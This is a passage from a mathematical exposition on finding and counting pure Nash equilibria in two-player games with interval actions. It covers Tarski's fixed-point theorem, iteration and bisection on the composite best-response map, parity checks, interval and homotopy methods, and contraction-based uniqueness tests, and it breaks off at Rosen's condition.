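| Curves | Composite map h | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
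| Both rise | rises | at least one, even with jumps |
| Both fall | rises | at least one, even with jumps |
| One rises, the other falls | falls | at most one if best responses are unique, and exactly one if the curves are also continuous |
| One rises continuously, the other never jumps down | never jumps down | at least one |

Both best-response curves rise in the three-equilibrium game and fall in the game between the two firms, as the signs of the cross-partials found earlier imply. In the jump game, player 1's curve falls and player 2's rises.

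### When both curves rise

Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that every increasing map from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered set where every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For the interval [0, 1], which is a complete lattice, the proof takes only a few lines.

Let A be the set of all x with h(x) ≥ x, which contains 0, and let u be its least upper bound. Every x in A satisfies x ≤ u, so x ≤ h(x) ≤ h(u), because h is increasing. Thus h(u) is an upper bound of A, so u ≤ h(u). Applying h to both sides gives h(u) ≤ h(h(u)), which puts h(u) in A, so h(u) ≤ u. Therefore h(u) = u.

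Every fixed point belongs to A, so u is the largest fixed point. The smallest fixed point is the greatest lower bound of the set of x with h(x) ≤ x. The proof doesn't use continuity, but the interval must include its endpoints. For example, the map h(x) = (1 + x)/2 is increasing on [0, 1) but has no fixed point there.

If there are ties, we can define h using each player's largest best response. At any pure equilibrium (x, y), y is at most the largest response to x, and x is at most the largest response to y, so h(x) ≥ x. The fixed point u therefore gives an equilibrium in which both actions are at least as large as in any other. Using the smallest best responses instead gives an equilibrium in which both actions are at least as small as in any other. The coordination game, where both curves jump, has (0, 0) as its smallest equilibrium and (1, 1) as its largest.

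These extreme responses exist if each payoff is upper semicontinuous in the player's own action, even if it jumps in the other player's action. In 1994, Lin Zhou extended the theorem to much more general action sets and showed that the equilibria form a complete lattice. Yu found that Zhou's proof relied on two false statements about lattices and gave a corrected version, but the argument for two intervals doesn't depend on those statements.

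### Iterating from the corners

Applying h repeatedly from x = 0 can find the smallest fixed point. The first step can't decrease x, and since h is increasing, no later step can either. The sequence can't pass any fixed point x*, because x ≤ x* implies h(x) ≤ h(x*) = x*. It therefore converges to a limit no larger than the smallest fixed point. If h is continuous, the limit is a fixed point, so it is the smallest. Starting at x = 1 gives the largest fixed point in the same way.

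In the three-equilibrium game, player 2 responds to x with 0.1 + 0.8x, and player 1 responds to y with 3y² - 2y³.

| Step | x, from 0 | x, from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.959 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.952 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.948 |
| Limit | 0.058 | 0.942 |

The smallest equilibrium is about (0.058, 0.146) and the largest about (0.942, 0.854). Near each limit, each step multiplies the remaining distance by about 0.6, and eight steps bring x within 0.001 of its limit. Stopping early still gives valid bounds. For example, three steps from each end show that x lies between 0.048 and 0.952 in every pure equilibrium. But the iteration skips any equilibria in between, so you can't use it to count them.

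The bounds also apply to mixed equilibria. Player 2's target 0.1 + 0.8x is never below 0.1, so 0.1 is always better than anything smaller. Once player 2 rules out those smaller actions, player 1 always does better with 0.028 than with anything smaller. Repeating this removes exactly the actions that the iteration has passed, so neither player puts positive probability on them at an equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos credit the general result to Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. If the two iterations end at the same point, that point is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed.

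The iteration still converges to a fixed point when best responses jump, provided payoffs are continuous and we choose the smallest best response when coming from below and the largest when coming from above. Suppose a rising sequence of actions converges to x, and player 2's smallest best responses to them converge to y. The best-response graph is closed, so y is a best response to x. None of these responses exceeds the smallest best response to x, so y doesn't either. Therefore y is the smallest best response to x, and the limit of the iteration is a fixed point.

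### Comparing equilibria

If each payoff also rises with the other player's action, both players like the largest equilibrium (x̄, ȳ) at least as much as any other equilibrium (x, y). For player 1,

u1(x̄, ȳ) ≥ u1(x, ȳ) ≥ u1(x, y),

where the first inequality holds because x̄ is a best response to ȳ, and the second because ȳ ≥ y. This is why both players preferred (1, 1) in the game with a whole line of equilibria.

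We can also predict how the largest and smallest equilibria move when a payoff changes. If the change raises a player's best responses, h moves up, so the set where h(x) ≥ x grows, the set where h(x) ≤ x shrinks, and the largest and smallest fixed points cannot fall. In the three-equilibrium game, replacing the 0.1 in player 2's payoff with 0.12 raises player 1's smallest equilibrium action from 0.058 to 0.119 and the largest from 0.942 to 0.970. Equilibria in between may fall.

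### When both curves fall

If both best-response curves fall, we can make them both rise by reversing the order of one player's actions, replacing y with z = 1 - y. This changes the sign of both cross-partials, so the results of the previous three subsections apply to x and z, except for the comparison of payoffs, which we have to check separately. In the original actions, the equilibrium with the largest x has the smallest y.

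For the two firms, h(x) = (1 + x)/4. Iterating h from 0 gives 1/4, 5/16, 21/64, …, and iterating from 1 gives 1/2, 3/8, 11/32, …. Both sequences converge to 1/3, so (1/3, 1/3) is the only equilibrium.

This conclusion requires the test to hold on the whole square. In the version where the price can't fall below zero, iterating with the formula (1 - y)/2 gives the same two sequences but misses a second equilibrium at (1, 1). When firm 2 produces 1, every quantity is a best response for firm 1, including quantities far above those it would choose against a smaller y, so single crossing fails.

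Reversing the order works only with two players. With three, reversing player 2's actions fixes the relations between players 1 and 2 and between players 2 and 3, but leaves the one between players 1 and 3 unchanged. In fact, three falling best responses need not have a pure equilibrium. Let each player i choose xᵢ from [0, 1] and receive

xᵢ² - xᵢ(1/2 + xⱼ),

where player 1 looks at player 2's action, player 2 at player 3's, and player 3 at player 1's. This payoff is convex in xᵢ, so the best response is 1 if xⱼ < 1/2 and 0 if xⱼ > 1/2. If player 1 chooses 1, player 3 chooses 0, player 2 chooses 1, and player 1 should choose 0. If player 1 chooses 0, the same reasoning leads back to 1. With two players looking at each other, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both equilibria.

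If payoffs jump in the other player's action, iterating from a corner may converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic Supplements" in Games with Polylinear Interactions*, gives a two-player example with falling best responses. When the players respond in turn from (0, 1), player 1's actions are 1/4, 3/8 and so on, and player 2's are 3/4, 5/8 and so on. Both approach 1/2, but player 2's best response to 1/2 is 1/4. Restarting from (1/2, 1/2) leads to (1, 0), the only equilibrium. Olszewski (2021) explains in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices* that, in general, an increasing map with jumps can require restarting from a limit in this way, while one ordinary sequence of iterations is enough for a continuous map.

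### When one curve rises and the other falls

Here h falls, so h(x) - x strictly falls and can equal zero at most once. If both curves are continuous, the intermediate value theorem guarantees at least one zero, as before, so there is exactly one. The game with u1 = x(y - x) and u2 = y(1 - x - y) is an example, and its only equilibrium is (1/5, 2/5).

h can jump across the diagonal without meeting it. In the jump game, h drops from 0.8 to 0.2 at x ≈ 0.490 and never equals x. But a jump doesn't always prevent the best-response curves from meeting. If player 2's payoff is -(y - 0.6 - x²)² instead, player 2's best response is always at least 0.6, so it can only meet the left-hand strand of player 1's curve, which it does at about (0.191, 0.636).

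The guarantee of at most one equilibrium depends on best responses being unique. If player 2's best response in the jump game is always 0.5, player 2's curve is flat, which counts as rising. But player 1's best responses to 0.5 are 0.2 and 0.8, so (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5) are both equilibria.

### Curves that never jump down

A best-response curve can guarantee an equilibrium without rising everywhere. This idea comes from work on Cournot's model in the 1960s, when McManus studied identical firms whose marginal cost doesn't fall with output. According to Novshek's *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium* (1984), McManus showed that such a firm's best-response curve can jump only upward, so it must cross the line on which all firms produce the same amount. John Roberts and Hugo Sonnenschein used the same fact in 1976. Amir and De Castro don't consider McManus's proof fully rigorous.

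To see why the curve can't jump down with two firms, let P be the price as a function of total output and C the cost. Firm 1 earns xP(x + y) - C(x). Suppose it chooses total output z = x + y instead of x. Its payoff becomes

(z - y)P(z) - C(z - y),

which has the cross-partial -P′(z) + C″(z - y) in z and y. This is nonnegative if the price falls with output and marginal cost doesn't fall. So the best total output rises with y, and firm 1's own output, z - y, can never fall by more than firm 2's rises. It may jump up, but not down.

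A function f is quasi-increasing if, at every x,

lim sup of f(t) as t ↑ x ≤ f(x) ≤ lim inf of f(t) as t ↓ x.

Here lim sup and lim inf are the highest and lowest values that f approaches from that side. A quasi-decreasing function satisfies the reverse inequalities and never jumps up. Continuous functions are both quasi-increasing and quasi-decreasing.

Suppose f is quasi-increasing and g is quasi-decreasing on an interval [a, b]. If f(a) ≥ g(a) and f(b) ≤ g(b), then f(x) = g(x) for some x in the interval, by Tarski's intersection theorem. The proof uses the difference d = f - g, which is quasi-increasing, and the least upper bound u of the points where d ≥ 0.

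- Either u is one of these points, or such points approach u from the left. In both cases d(u) ≥ 0, because d can't jump down on reaching u.
- If u = b, then d(u) ≤ 0 by assumption. If u < b, then d < 0 everywhere to the right of u, so d(u) ≤ 0, because d can't jump down on leaving u.

So d(u) = 0. Taking g(x) = x shows that every quasi-increasing map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Tarski originally required f to be increasing and g to be continuous, but A. P. Morse noticed in 1949 that weaker conditions are enough for real functions.

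McManus needed identical firms, but Amir and De Castro apply the theorem to players who can differ. Suppose b2 is continuous and increasing, and b1 is quasi-increasing. As t approaches x from the left, b2(t) approaches b2(x) from below or equals it, so b1(b2(t)) can't approach anything above b1(b2(x)). Likewise, as t approaches x from the right, b1(b2(t)) can't approach anything below b1(b2(x)). So h(x) = b1(b2(x)) is quasi-increasing and has a fixed point. Reversing the order of player 2's actions gives the matching result for a b2 that is continuous and decreasing and a b1 that never jumps up.

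Player 2's best-response curve has to be continuous. For example, let u1 = -(x - 1 + y)², and let player 2's payoff be -(y - 0.2)² when x < 0.5 and -(y - 0.8)² when x ≥ 0.5. Player 1's best response is 1 - y, which is continuous. Player 2's best response is increasing, but it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at x = 0.5. If x < 0.5, then player 2 chooses y = 0.2, and player 1's best response is 0.8. If x ≥ 0.5, then player 2 chooses y = 0.8, and player 1's best response is 0.2, so there is no pure equilibrium. In the 2015 version of their paper, Amir and De Castro infer the continuity of player 2's best response from conditions that this example meets, so their theorem needs the further assumption that player 2's payoff is continuous in both actions.

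Player 2's curve also has to rise. Novshek gives an example with two firms that have constant marginal costs of 1.10125 and 0.9525. The price falls from 2 to 1.01 as total output grows to 0.99, stays close to 1 until output reaches about 5.26, and then drops steeply to zero. Firm 1's curve falls continuously. Firm 2's curve jumps up from about 0.50 to 5.21 when firm 1 produces 0.0525, because selling a huge amount at a small margin then becomes worthwhile. Neither curve jumps down, yet they never meet. Firm 1 produces at least 0.18 when firm 2's output is small, which makes firm 2 switch to the large output. Firm 1 then produces nothing, so firm 2 returns to the small output.

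Novshek's own theorem covers any number of non-identical firms if each firm's marginal revenue falls as the others produce more. All the best-response curves then fall, and each firm's best response depends only on the others' total output, so the three-player problem above does not arise. Kukushkin doubts that Novshek's original argument is a proof, but published a rigorous version in 1994.

### Testing for downward jumps

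The change of variable used for the two firms works for other payoffs too. Amir and De Castro set z = x + k(y) for some continuous, increasing function k. If u1(z - k(y), y) has increasing differences in z and y, the best z rises with y. (The interval of possible z moves up as y rises, but the earlier proof still works.) Then b1(y) equals a rising function minus a continuous one, so it can't jump down. For smooth payoffs, the condition is

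u1_xy ≥ k′(y)·u1_xx at every (x, y).

When u1_xy is negative, this requires u1_xx to be negative too. In the jump game at x = 0.5, u1_xy is -0.05 but u1_xx is 0.36, so no increasing k works. We should expect this because player 1's best-response curve jumps down.

Amir and De Castro use a different change of variable for a market in which firm 1 sets a price and firm 2 sets a quantity. Let x be firm 1's price and y firm 2's quantity, with no costs, and suppose their goods are imperfect substitutes, with

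u1 = x(1 - x - y/2), u2 = y(1/2 + x/2 - 3y/4).

The best responses are b1(y) = 1/2 - y/4, which decreases in y, and b2(x) = (1 + x)/3, which increases in x. Their curves cross once, at (5/13, 6/13).

With other demand functions, firm 1's curve might jump. Suppose firm 1 chooses its output instead of its price. If its marginal revenue falls as firm 2 produces more, its best output falls with y and can only jump down, so its price can only jump up. An equilibrium then exists if firm 2's curve rises continuously. It does if firm 2's payoff is continuous, is strictly quasi-concave in y, and has increasing differences in y and x.

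Choosing output also helps when both firms set prices and one has economies of scale. Production cost depends only on output, so it drops out of the cross-partial whatever its shape. With suitable demand, that firm's best price never jumps up. But the matching result requires the other firm's best price to fall continuously as the first firm's price rises. Amir and De Castro acknowledge that the demand condition for this is quite restrictive.

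### Discontinuous payoffs

Ghiselli Ricci extends the fixed-point theorem to composite maps whose values are sets. Let m(x) be the smallest element of h(x), and s(x) the top of the unbroken piece of h(x) that contains m(x). If each h(x) is nonempty and closed, h has a fixed point when, at every x,

lim sup of s(t) as t ↑ x ≤ s(x), and lim sup of m(t) as t ↓ x ≥ m(x).

Unlike Kakutani's theorem, this doesn't require a closed graph.

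From it Ghiselli Ricci derives a theorem for games with discontinuous payoffs, under three conditions:

- Both payoffs are upper semicontinuous.
- Each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own action.
- For a fixed action of one's own, the payoff against any action of the opponent equals the highest value it approaches as the opponent's action shifts slightly.

In his example, player 1 receives y/2 if y < 1/2 and x + y + 1/4 otherwise, and player 2's payoff has the same form with the roles reversed. This game isn't better-reply secure, so Reny's theorem does not apply. The pair (1, 1) is an equilibrium, and so is every pair of actions below 1/2, because neither player can then affect their own payoff. But the payoffs have increasing differences, since player 1 gains nothing from raising x when y < 1/2 and gains the full increase when y ≥ 1/2. Tarski's fixed-point theorem is therefore enough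 to prove that an equilibrium exists.

The game theorem is also false as printed. Let player 1 receive x if y < 1/2 and 2 - x if y ≥ 1/2, and let u2 = -(y - x)². This game meets all three conditions but has no equilibrium. Player 2 matches player 1, so an equilibrium would need x = y, but player 1's best response is 1 when y < 1/2 and 0 when y ≥ 1/2. The proof assumes that player 1's payoff approaches its value at y = 1/2 along every sequence, but it does so only when y approaches 1/2 from above. The fixed-point theorem itself is correct, so with discontinuous payoffs it is safer to check that theorem's two inequalities on h directly. In this game h drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2, which violates the first inequality.

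## Finding every crossing of the two curves

When both curves rise, iterating from the corners finds the smallest and largest equilibria but skips any in between. To find them all, let

F(x) = h(x) - x.

If best responses are single-valued, each zero of F gives one pure equilibrium, so the task is to find every zero of F on its interval.

### Closing in on one crossing

As we saw earlier, F is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1. To find a zero between them, bisection computes F at the midpoint of the interval and keeps the right half if F is positive there, or the left half if F is negative. The kept interval still has F ≥ 0 at its left end and F ≤ 0 at its right end, so it still contains a zero if F is continuous.

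In the three-equilibrium game, F(0) = 0.028 and F(0.4) = -0.019, so we can start from [0, 0.4].

| Step | Midpoint | F at midpoint | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | -0.0324 | [0, 0.2] |
| 2 | 0.1 | -0.0145 | [0, 0.1] |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.0033 | [0.05, 0.1] |
| 4 | 0.075 | -0.0064 | [0.05, 0.075] |
| 5 | 0.0625 | -0.0018 | [0.05, 0.0625] |

After k steps the width is 0.4/2ᵏ, which falls below 10⁻⁶ at k = 19. Newton's method is faster near a zero but less reliable. From x = 0.1 it reaches 0.0581 in three steps, but from x = 0.25, where F is almost flat, its first step goes to x = 4.5.

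No method for general maps in two or more dimensions needs so few evaluations. In one dimension, the sign of F shows on which side a zero must lie, but in a square, knowing where the map sends a point doesn't rule out either half. Spencer Shellman and Kris Sikorski proved that if a map can stretch distances, no finite number of evaluations guarantees a point close to a fixed point. Whatever points one tests, two maps can agree at all of them but have their only fixed points on opposite edges of the square. Even finding a point that the map moves by at most ε can take on the order of 1/ε evaluations in two dimensions, or about a million for ε = 10⁻⁶. The games here avoid this because substitution reduces the search to a line. With three players, or two numbers per player, substitution generally leaves more than one unknown.

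Bisection finds only some of the zeros. It keeps F > 0 at the left end of its interval and F < 0 at the right end, so it can't converge to a crossing where F rises from negative to positive. In the three-equilibrium game, F rises through zero at x = 0.5. Bisection on [0, 1] finds that equilibrium only because its first midpoint is exactly 0.5. Splitting the interval at 0.49 instead leads to the smallest equilibrium, and splitting it at 0.51 leads to the largest.

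The same property lets bisection work for some maps with jumps. If h never jumps down, F can't drop from positive to negative without reaching zero, so the limit of the intervals is a fixed point.

### Ruling out the rest of the interval

Checking F for sign changes on a grid can miss pairs of equilibria that lie in the same cell. In the three-equilibrium game, F is positive at both 0 and 0.6, yet two equilibria lie between them. To rule out equilibria in a cell, we need a bound on how fast F can change.

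Suppose |F′| ≤ L everywhere. Take a cell of width w with midpoint m. No point in the cell is more than w/2 from m, so

|F(x)| ≥ |F(m)| - Lw/2.

If |F(m)| > Lw/2, the cell contains no equilibrium and we can discard it. We split the remaining cells in half and test again. If the computed values of h may be off by up to η, the threshold becomes Lw/2 + η.

By the chain rule, the slope of h is b1′(y)·b2′(x) at y = b2(x). In the three-equilibrium game this is 4.8y(1 - y). Player 2's responses lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the slope of h lies between 0.432 and 1.2, and the slope of F lies between -0.568 and 0.2. We can therefore use L = 0.568.

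With ten cells of width 0.1, the threshold is 0.0284. Only [0.2, 0.3] and [0.7, 0.8] pass it, both with |F| = 0.034 at the midpoint. Halving the other eight gives sixteen cells of width 0.05 and a threshold of 0.0142. The test now discards twelve of them and leaves

[0.05, 0.1], [0.45, 0.5], [0.5, 0.55] and [0.9, 0.95].

After 26 evaluations, we know that every pure equilibrium has x in [0.05, 0.1], [0.45, 0.55] or [0.9, 0.95]. F has opposite signs at the two ends of each interval, so each contains at least one zero. Each contains only one, because F falls throughout the outer two intervals, with a slope of at most -0.29, and rises throughout the middle one, with a slope of at least 0.19. The game therefore has exactly three pure equilibria, and we can find them to any accuracy by bisection on each interval, with the signs reversed on the middle one.

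A few cells always remain next to a zero of F. If F has slope s there, about L/|s| cells remain, however small the cells are, so a shallow crossing leaves more of them. Once few cells are left, it is therefore better to switch to checking the sign of F′ than to keep halving.

### The exact equilibria

For this game, algebra gives the same answer. Player 2's condition is x = (y - 0.1)/0.8, and player 1's is x = 3y² - 2y³. Setting them equal and clearing fractions gives

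16y³ - 24y² + 10y - 1 = 0.

The polynomial factors as (2y - 1)(8y² - 8y + 1), so one root is y = 1/2. The quadratic factor gives the other two, y = 1/2 ± √2/4, and the corresponding actions of player 1 are x = 1/2 ± 5√2/16.

| x | y | Slope of h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 0.146 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.942 | 0.854 | 0.6 |

### Counting as a check

A crossing is clean if the slope of h there is not 1. If h is continuous and all its crossings are clean and lie strictly inside the interval, then F starts positive and ends negative. Its crossings must therefore alternate between downward and upward, starting and ending with a downward one, so the number of equilibria is odd. The slope of h is below 1 at each downward crossing and above 1 at each upward crossing, which gives the alternating slopes in the table.

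The alternation can also show where a missing equilibrium lies. Kirst, Schwarze and Stein (2022), in *A branch-and-bound algorithm for non-convex Nash equilibrium problems*, solve a game on [0, 10] in which each player's best response to the other's action t is (t - 4)² + 2, or 10 if that is smaller. Solving the two equations without the cap gives four equilibria:

| x | y | Slope of h |
|---|---|---|
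| 2.382 | 4.618 | -4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4.618 | 2.382 | -4 |
| 6 | 6 | 16 |

Four is even, so at least one crossing is missing. The slope of h at the last crossing found, x = 6, is above 1, so F is positive just after it and has to return to zero further right. It does so at (10, 10), where both players are at the cap and the slope of h is 0. The check can't detect when a search misses two neighbouring crossings, because the remaining slopes still alternate.

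Robert Wilson proved a related theorem in 1971: almost all finite games have an odd number of mixed equilibria. The coordination game above is typical, with three. Harsanyi gave another proof in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* and showed that the exceptions form a closed set of measure zero among all games of a given size. Wilson's theorem is about mixed equilibria of finite games, so it doesn't imply that the number of pure equilibria on an interval is odd; the jump game, for example, has none.

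*An odd theorem* (Eaves, 1970) proves a closer parallel. A continuous, piecewise linear map from a bounded convex polyhedron to itself has an odd number of fixed points if each of them lies inside a linear piece. On [0, 1], this condition excludes fixed points at endpoints and at kinks. It also excludes a piece that runs along the diagonal, because the ends of that piece would be fixed points.

*Oddness of the number of Nash equilibria* (Bich and Fixary, 2024) extends the oddness result to large classes of games with polynomial payoffs. *Finiteness and Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Dubey, 1978) shows that the number of equilibria is almost always finite when the payoffs and strategy sets are smooth. An infinite or even count is therefore a reason to recheck the count, but the game may be an exception, like the game with a whole line of equilibria.

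### Equilibria at the endpoints

F can't change sign at an endpoint of player 1's interval, because it isn't defined on the other side. We can still use the parity check if we extend h beyond the interval as a constant. F is then positive to the left of 0 and negative to the right of 1. So an endpoint equilibrium counts as a crossing if the slope of h there is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

The earlier game with a line of equilibria has only two, (0, 0) and (1, 1), when player 1's payoff is changed to 1.1xy - x²/2. The slope of h is 1.1 at the first and 0 at the second, so only (1, 1) counts under this rule, and the total is odd. Counting both would give an even total, which would look like an error.

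Sometimes the analyst chooses the endpoints, for example by capping prices to bound the action sets. *More strategies, more Nash equilibria* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2005) proves that in two-player games on intervals, the number of pure equilibria never falls as the action sets grow, if payoffs are continuous and strictly quasi-concave in the player's own action. The composite map shows why a tighter cap can't add equilibria. If we cap x at c, the only new equilibrium can be at x = c, and it requires h(c) ≥ c. But then the original F was at least 0 at c and at most 0 at 1, so the original game had an equilibrium somewhere in [c, 1], which the one at c replaces.

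An equilibrium at a cap may still be an artefact of where we put the cap. If we raise the cap in the game by Kirst and colleagues from 10 to 20, the fifth equilibrium moves from (10, 10) to (20, 20), while the other four stay where they are.

### Curves that touch without crossing

Let player 2's best response in the three-equilibrium game be c + 0.8x instead of 0.1 + 0.8x. As c rises from 0.1, the smallest and middle equilibria move towards each other. At c ≈ 0.1272 they merge at about (0.211, 0.296). The slope of h there is exactly 1, and F touches zero without changing sign. With a slightly larger c, only the largest equilibrium remains.

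At the merging point the game has two equilibria, and a search for sign changes finds only one of them. The exclusion scan keeps the cells around the other but can't determine whether they contain an equilibrium. As the cells shrink, the number of undecided cells near such a point grows, but their total width goes to zero. Solving F′(x) = 0 and computing F at the solution resolves these cells. If F is zero there, the curves touch. Otherwise, the sign of F shows whether they cross twice or don't meet.

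Rounding can make it impossible to decide numerically whether the curves meet, but the difference would barely matter to the players. With c = 0.13, the lowest value of F near the former merging point is about 0.0035, so there is no equilibrium nearby. In this game, player 1's regret at (x, b2(x)) is F(x)², which is about 0.000012 where F is lowest.

### False crossings at a jump

If h jumps down across the diagonal, bisection converges to a point that is not an equilibrium. In the jump game, bisection starting from [0, 1] takes 20 steps to narrow the interval around x ≈ 0.490 to less than 10⁻⁶. At this point h drops from 0.8 to 0.2, so F drops from 0.310 to -0.290 without reaching zero.

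A program that stops as soon as the interval is narrow would report (0.490, 0.5) as an equilibrium. Player 2 has no regret there, but player 1 gets -0.0081 and could get 0 by playing 0.2 or 0.8. This regret is nearly a third of the gap between player 1's best and worst payoffs against y = 0.5.

The size of F can be used to detect this error. In an interval that contains a true zero, |F| is at most L times the interval's width, so it shrinks as the interval does, whereas around a jump it stays large. A program should therefore check both the width and |F| before it stops, and compute both players' regrets at the answer. The exclusion test is also invalid in a cell that contains a jump, because no L bounds the change in F there.

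### Finding all solutions of polynomial equations

For polynomial payoffs, a computer can find every solution of the first-order conditions at once. *Finding all pure-strategy equilibria in games with continuous strategies* (Judd, Renner and Schmedders, 2012) does this with a homotopy method, which starts from a system whose solutions we know and gradually turns it into the system we want to solve. For a single equation of degree d, the starting equation can be zᵈ = 1, which has d complex solutions. The computer follows each solution as the equation changes.

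With several equations, the number of isolated solutions is at most the product of their degrees, so the computer follows that many paths, some of which go to infinity. It uses complex numbers because two real solutions can meet and disappear along the way. Multiplying the starting system by a random complex number ensures, with probability 1, that no paths meet before the end.

Their test is a pricing game between two firms. Each firm has some customers who want only its product, and both compete for 2,700 price-sensitive customers who want some of each. The first-order conditions contain square roots, and adding a variable removes them. This gives three polynomial equations of degrees 6, 10 and 10, so there are 6 × 10 × 10 = 600 paths.

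| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Paths followed | 600 |
| Finite solutions | 62 |
| Real solutions | 18 |
| All values positive | 9 |
| Each firm at a local maximum | 4 |
| Each firm at its global maximum | 2 |

In one equilibrium, the first firm charges 2.17 and sells to the mass market, while the second charges 25.16 and sells mostly to its own customers. In the other, the roles are reversed. The last check rules out both firms charging 1.757, which satisfies all the local conditions and earns each firm 504.6, because either could earn 607.3 by raising its price to about 25.22.

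The number of equilibria is even because best responses jump. A firm does best to price high when its rival prices low, and to price low when its rival prices high, so h jumps up between the two equilibria. F still changes sign three times, but the middle change is a false crossing. As the number of shared customers grows from 500, the game has one equilibrium up to 2,470, none from 2,471 to 2,480, two from 2,481 to 3,020, none from 3,021 to 3,317, and then one again. When best responses jump, we can't use the parity check to predict the number of equilibria.

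The method applies only to equations that can be put into polynomial form, and in 2012 the computers available to Judd and colleagues couldn't handle more than a few dozen equations. On their first run, the software failed on 268 of the 600 paths, but it then resolved those 268 with higher precision. Equilibria at endpoints also need separate equations.

### Searching the square with boxes

Interval methods also work for functions that aren't polynomials. Kubica and Woźniak (2010), in *An Interval Method for Seeking the Nash Equilibria of Non-cooperative Games*, search directly for points that satisfy the equilibrium conditions. They split the set of action pairs into boxes and use tests like the slope and curvature tests above to discard boxes that can't contain an equilibrium. An interval version of Newton's method narrows the remaining boxes. A second phase then checks for profitable deviations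 elsewhere, because a player in a surviving box may be at only a local maximum of their payoff.

In 2015, Kubica and Woźniak returned to three games from this earlier work, including the one with an equilibrium at (2, 3) that the two first-order conditions miss. Their newer program looked for strong equilibria, from which no group of players can all gain by moving together. All three equilibria of that game qualify, because player 1's cost is already zero at each. The program isolated them to an accuracy of 10⁻⁷ after 49 bisections, in about half a second. The search was complete, but the program listed all three as "possible" and none as "verified", so it did not prove that they were equilibria.

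Exact ties between payoffs seem to be one obstacle to verifying equilibria. *Advanced interval tools for computing solutions of continuous games* (Kubica, 2018) tests a game in which players choose positions on a rectangle and try to be far from each other. The program verified all 36 ordinary equilibria of the four-player game in about 0.7 seconds, but only four of the 36 in the three-player game. In the three-player equilibria, some players are indifferent between two corners, and interval arithmetic with rounding usually can't confirm that two payoffs are exactly equal.

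The method by Kirst and colleagues encloses every pure ε-equilibrium without needing derivatives or single-peaked payoffs. It discards a box if one player has a single action that does better than all of that player's actions in the box, against every action the other player has there. In their game with five equilibria and ε = 0.05, it ran for 121,520 iterations and left 64,194 boxes undecided. It confirmed six boxes, at least one near each equilibrium.

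The number of boxes is large partly because the task is harder. With ε = 0.05, each player can be up to about 0.32 away from an uncapped best response, so the algorithm has to cover whole regions rather than five points. For two players who each choose one number, scanning F usually takes much less computation if we can compute the best responses reliably.

If the game has no pure ε-equilibrium, the algorithm proves this by ending with an empty list. This would happen in the jump game for any ε below about 0.0038. The pair with the smallest regrets is close to (0.235, 0.378), where each player could gain about 0.0039, less than half of player 1's regret at the false crossing.

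## Testing whether the equilibrium is the only one

Scanning F counts the equilibria of one game with given numbers. A uniqueness test needs only bounds on slopes or second derivatives, so it can cover a whole class of games without locating any equilibrium. We already know there is at most one pure equilibrium if best responses are unique and one curve rises while the other falls, so the tests below matter most when both curves rise, both fall, or a curve changes direction.

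### A family with a known answer

Let player 2's target in the three-equilibrium game be 0.5 + k(x - 0.5), where k is a constant between -1 and 1:

u1(x, y) = -(x - 3y² + 2y³)²,

u2(x, y) = -(y - 0.5 - k(x - 0.5))².

The original game has k = 0.8. To find the equilibria for any k, write s = x - 0.5 and t = y - 0.5. The two best responses become

s = 1.5t - 2t³ and t = ks.

One solution is s = t = 0, so (0.5, 0.5) is always an equilibrium. For any other solution we can divide by t, which gives

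t² = 3/4 - 1/(2k).

The right side is zero or negative for k between 0 and 2/3. For negative k it exceeds 1, which would put y outside the interval. So (0.5, 0.5) is the only equilibrium for k up to 2/3. Above 2/3 there are two more, at

y = 0.5 ± √(3/4 - 1/(2k)), x = 0.5 ± √(3/4 - 1/(2k))/k.

At k = 0.7 they are about (0.230, 0.311) and (0.770, 0.689), and at k = 1 they are at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1).

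### Contraction

Suppose that the best-response curves are continuous, that |b1′| never exceeds L1 and |b2′| never exceeds L2, and that q = L1·L2 is below 1. A change in x then changes player 2's response by at most L2 times as much, and player 1's response to that by at most L1 times as much again. Caruso and colleagues use this product to bound the composite map:

|h(x) - h(x′)| ≤ q|x - x′| for all x and x′.

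Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. If x and x′ were both fixed points, |h(x) - h(x′)| would equal |x - x′|, which is possible only if x = x′. Since h is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, so the game has exactly one pure equilibrium.

In the family, L1 = 1.5 and L2 = |k|, so the contraction condition proves uniqueness when |k| < 2/3. For positive k, this covers almost the whole range in which the equilibrium is unique.

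The inequality also limits how far any trial action x is from the equilibrium action x*:

|x - x*| ≤ |h(x) - x|/(1 - q).

With k = 0.6 and x = 0.4, h(x) is about 0.4104 and q = 0.9, so the equilibrium lies within about 0.104 of the trial point. The true distance is 0.1.

*Game Theory in Supply Chain Analysis* (Cachon and Netessine, 2012), a survey for operations researchers, describes contraction as the most restrictive of the usual methods but also the most popular, because it is the easiest to verify. For two players, it requires each best-response slope to be below 1 in absolute value. This is stricter than necessary and fails for every k in the family, since player 1's slope reaches 1.5. The condition on the product of the slopes allows one curve to be steep if the other is flat enough.

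Their main example has two shops that stock the same product, and customers who find one shop sold out try the other. By the slope formula, a shop's best stock falls as its rival's stock rises. The size of the slope is the probability that the rival has sold out, given that the shop's total demand, including customers the rival couldn't serve, exactly equals its stock. This probability is below 1, so the equilibrium is unique. The test works even though the shops' best responses generally have no simple formula.

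The slope test requires continuous best-response curves. In the jump game, |b1′| is at most 0.07 wherever it exists and |b2′| is at most 1.72, so their product is at most about 0.12. Someone who checked only the slopes would conclude that the game has exactly one pure equilibrium, but it has none.

### Rosen's condition

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, took a different route, through the payoffs themselves. His condition, diagonal strict concavity, requires positive weights r1 and r2 such that, for any two different points (x, y) and (x′, y′),

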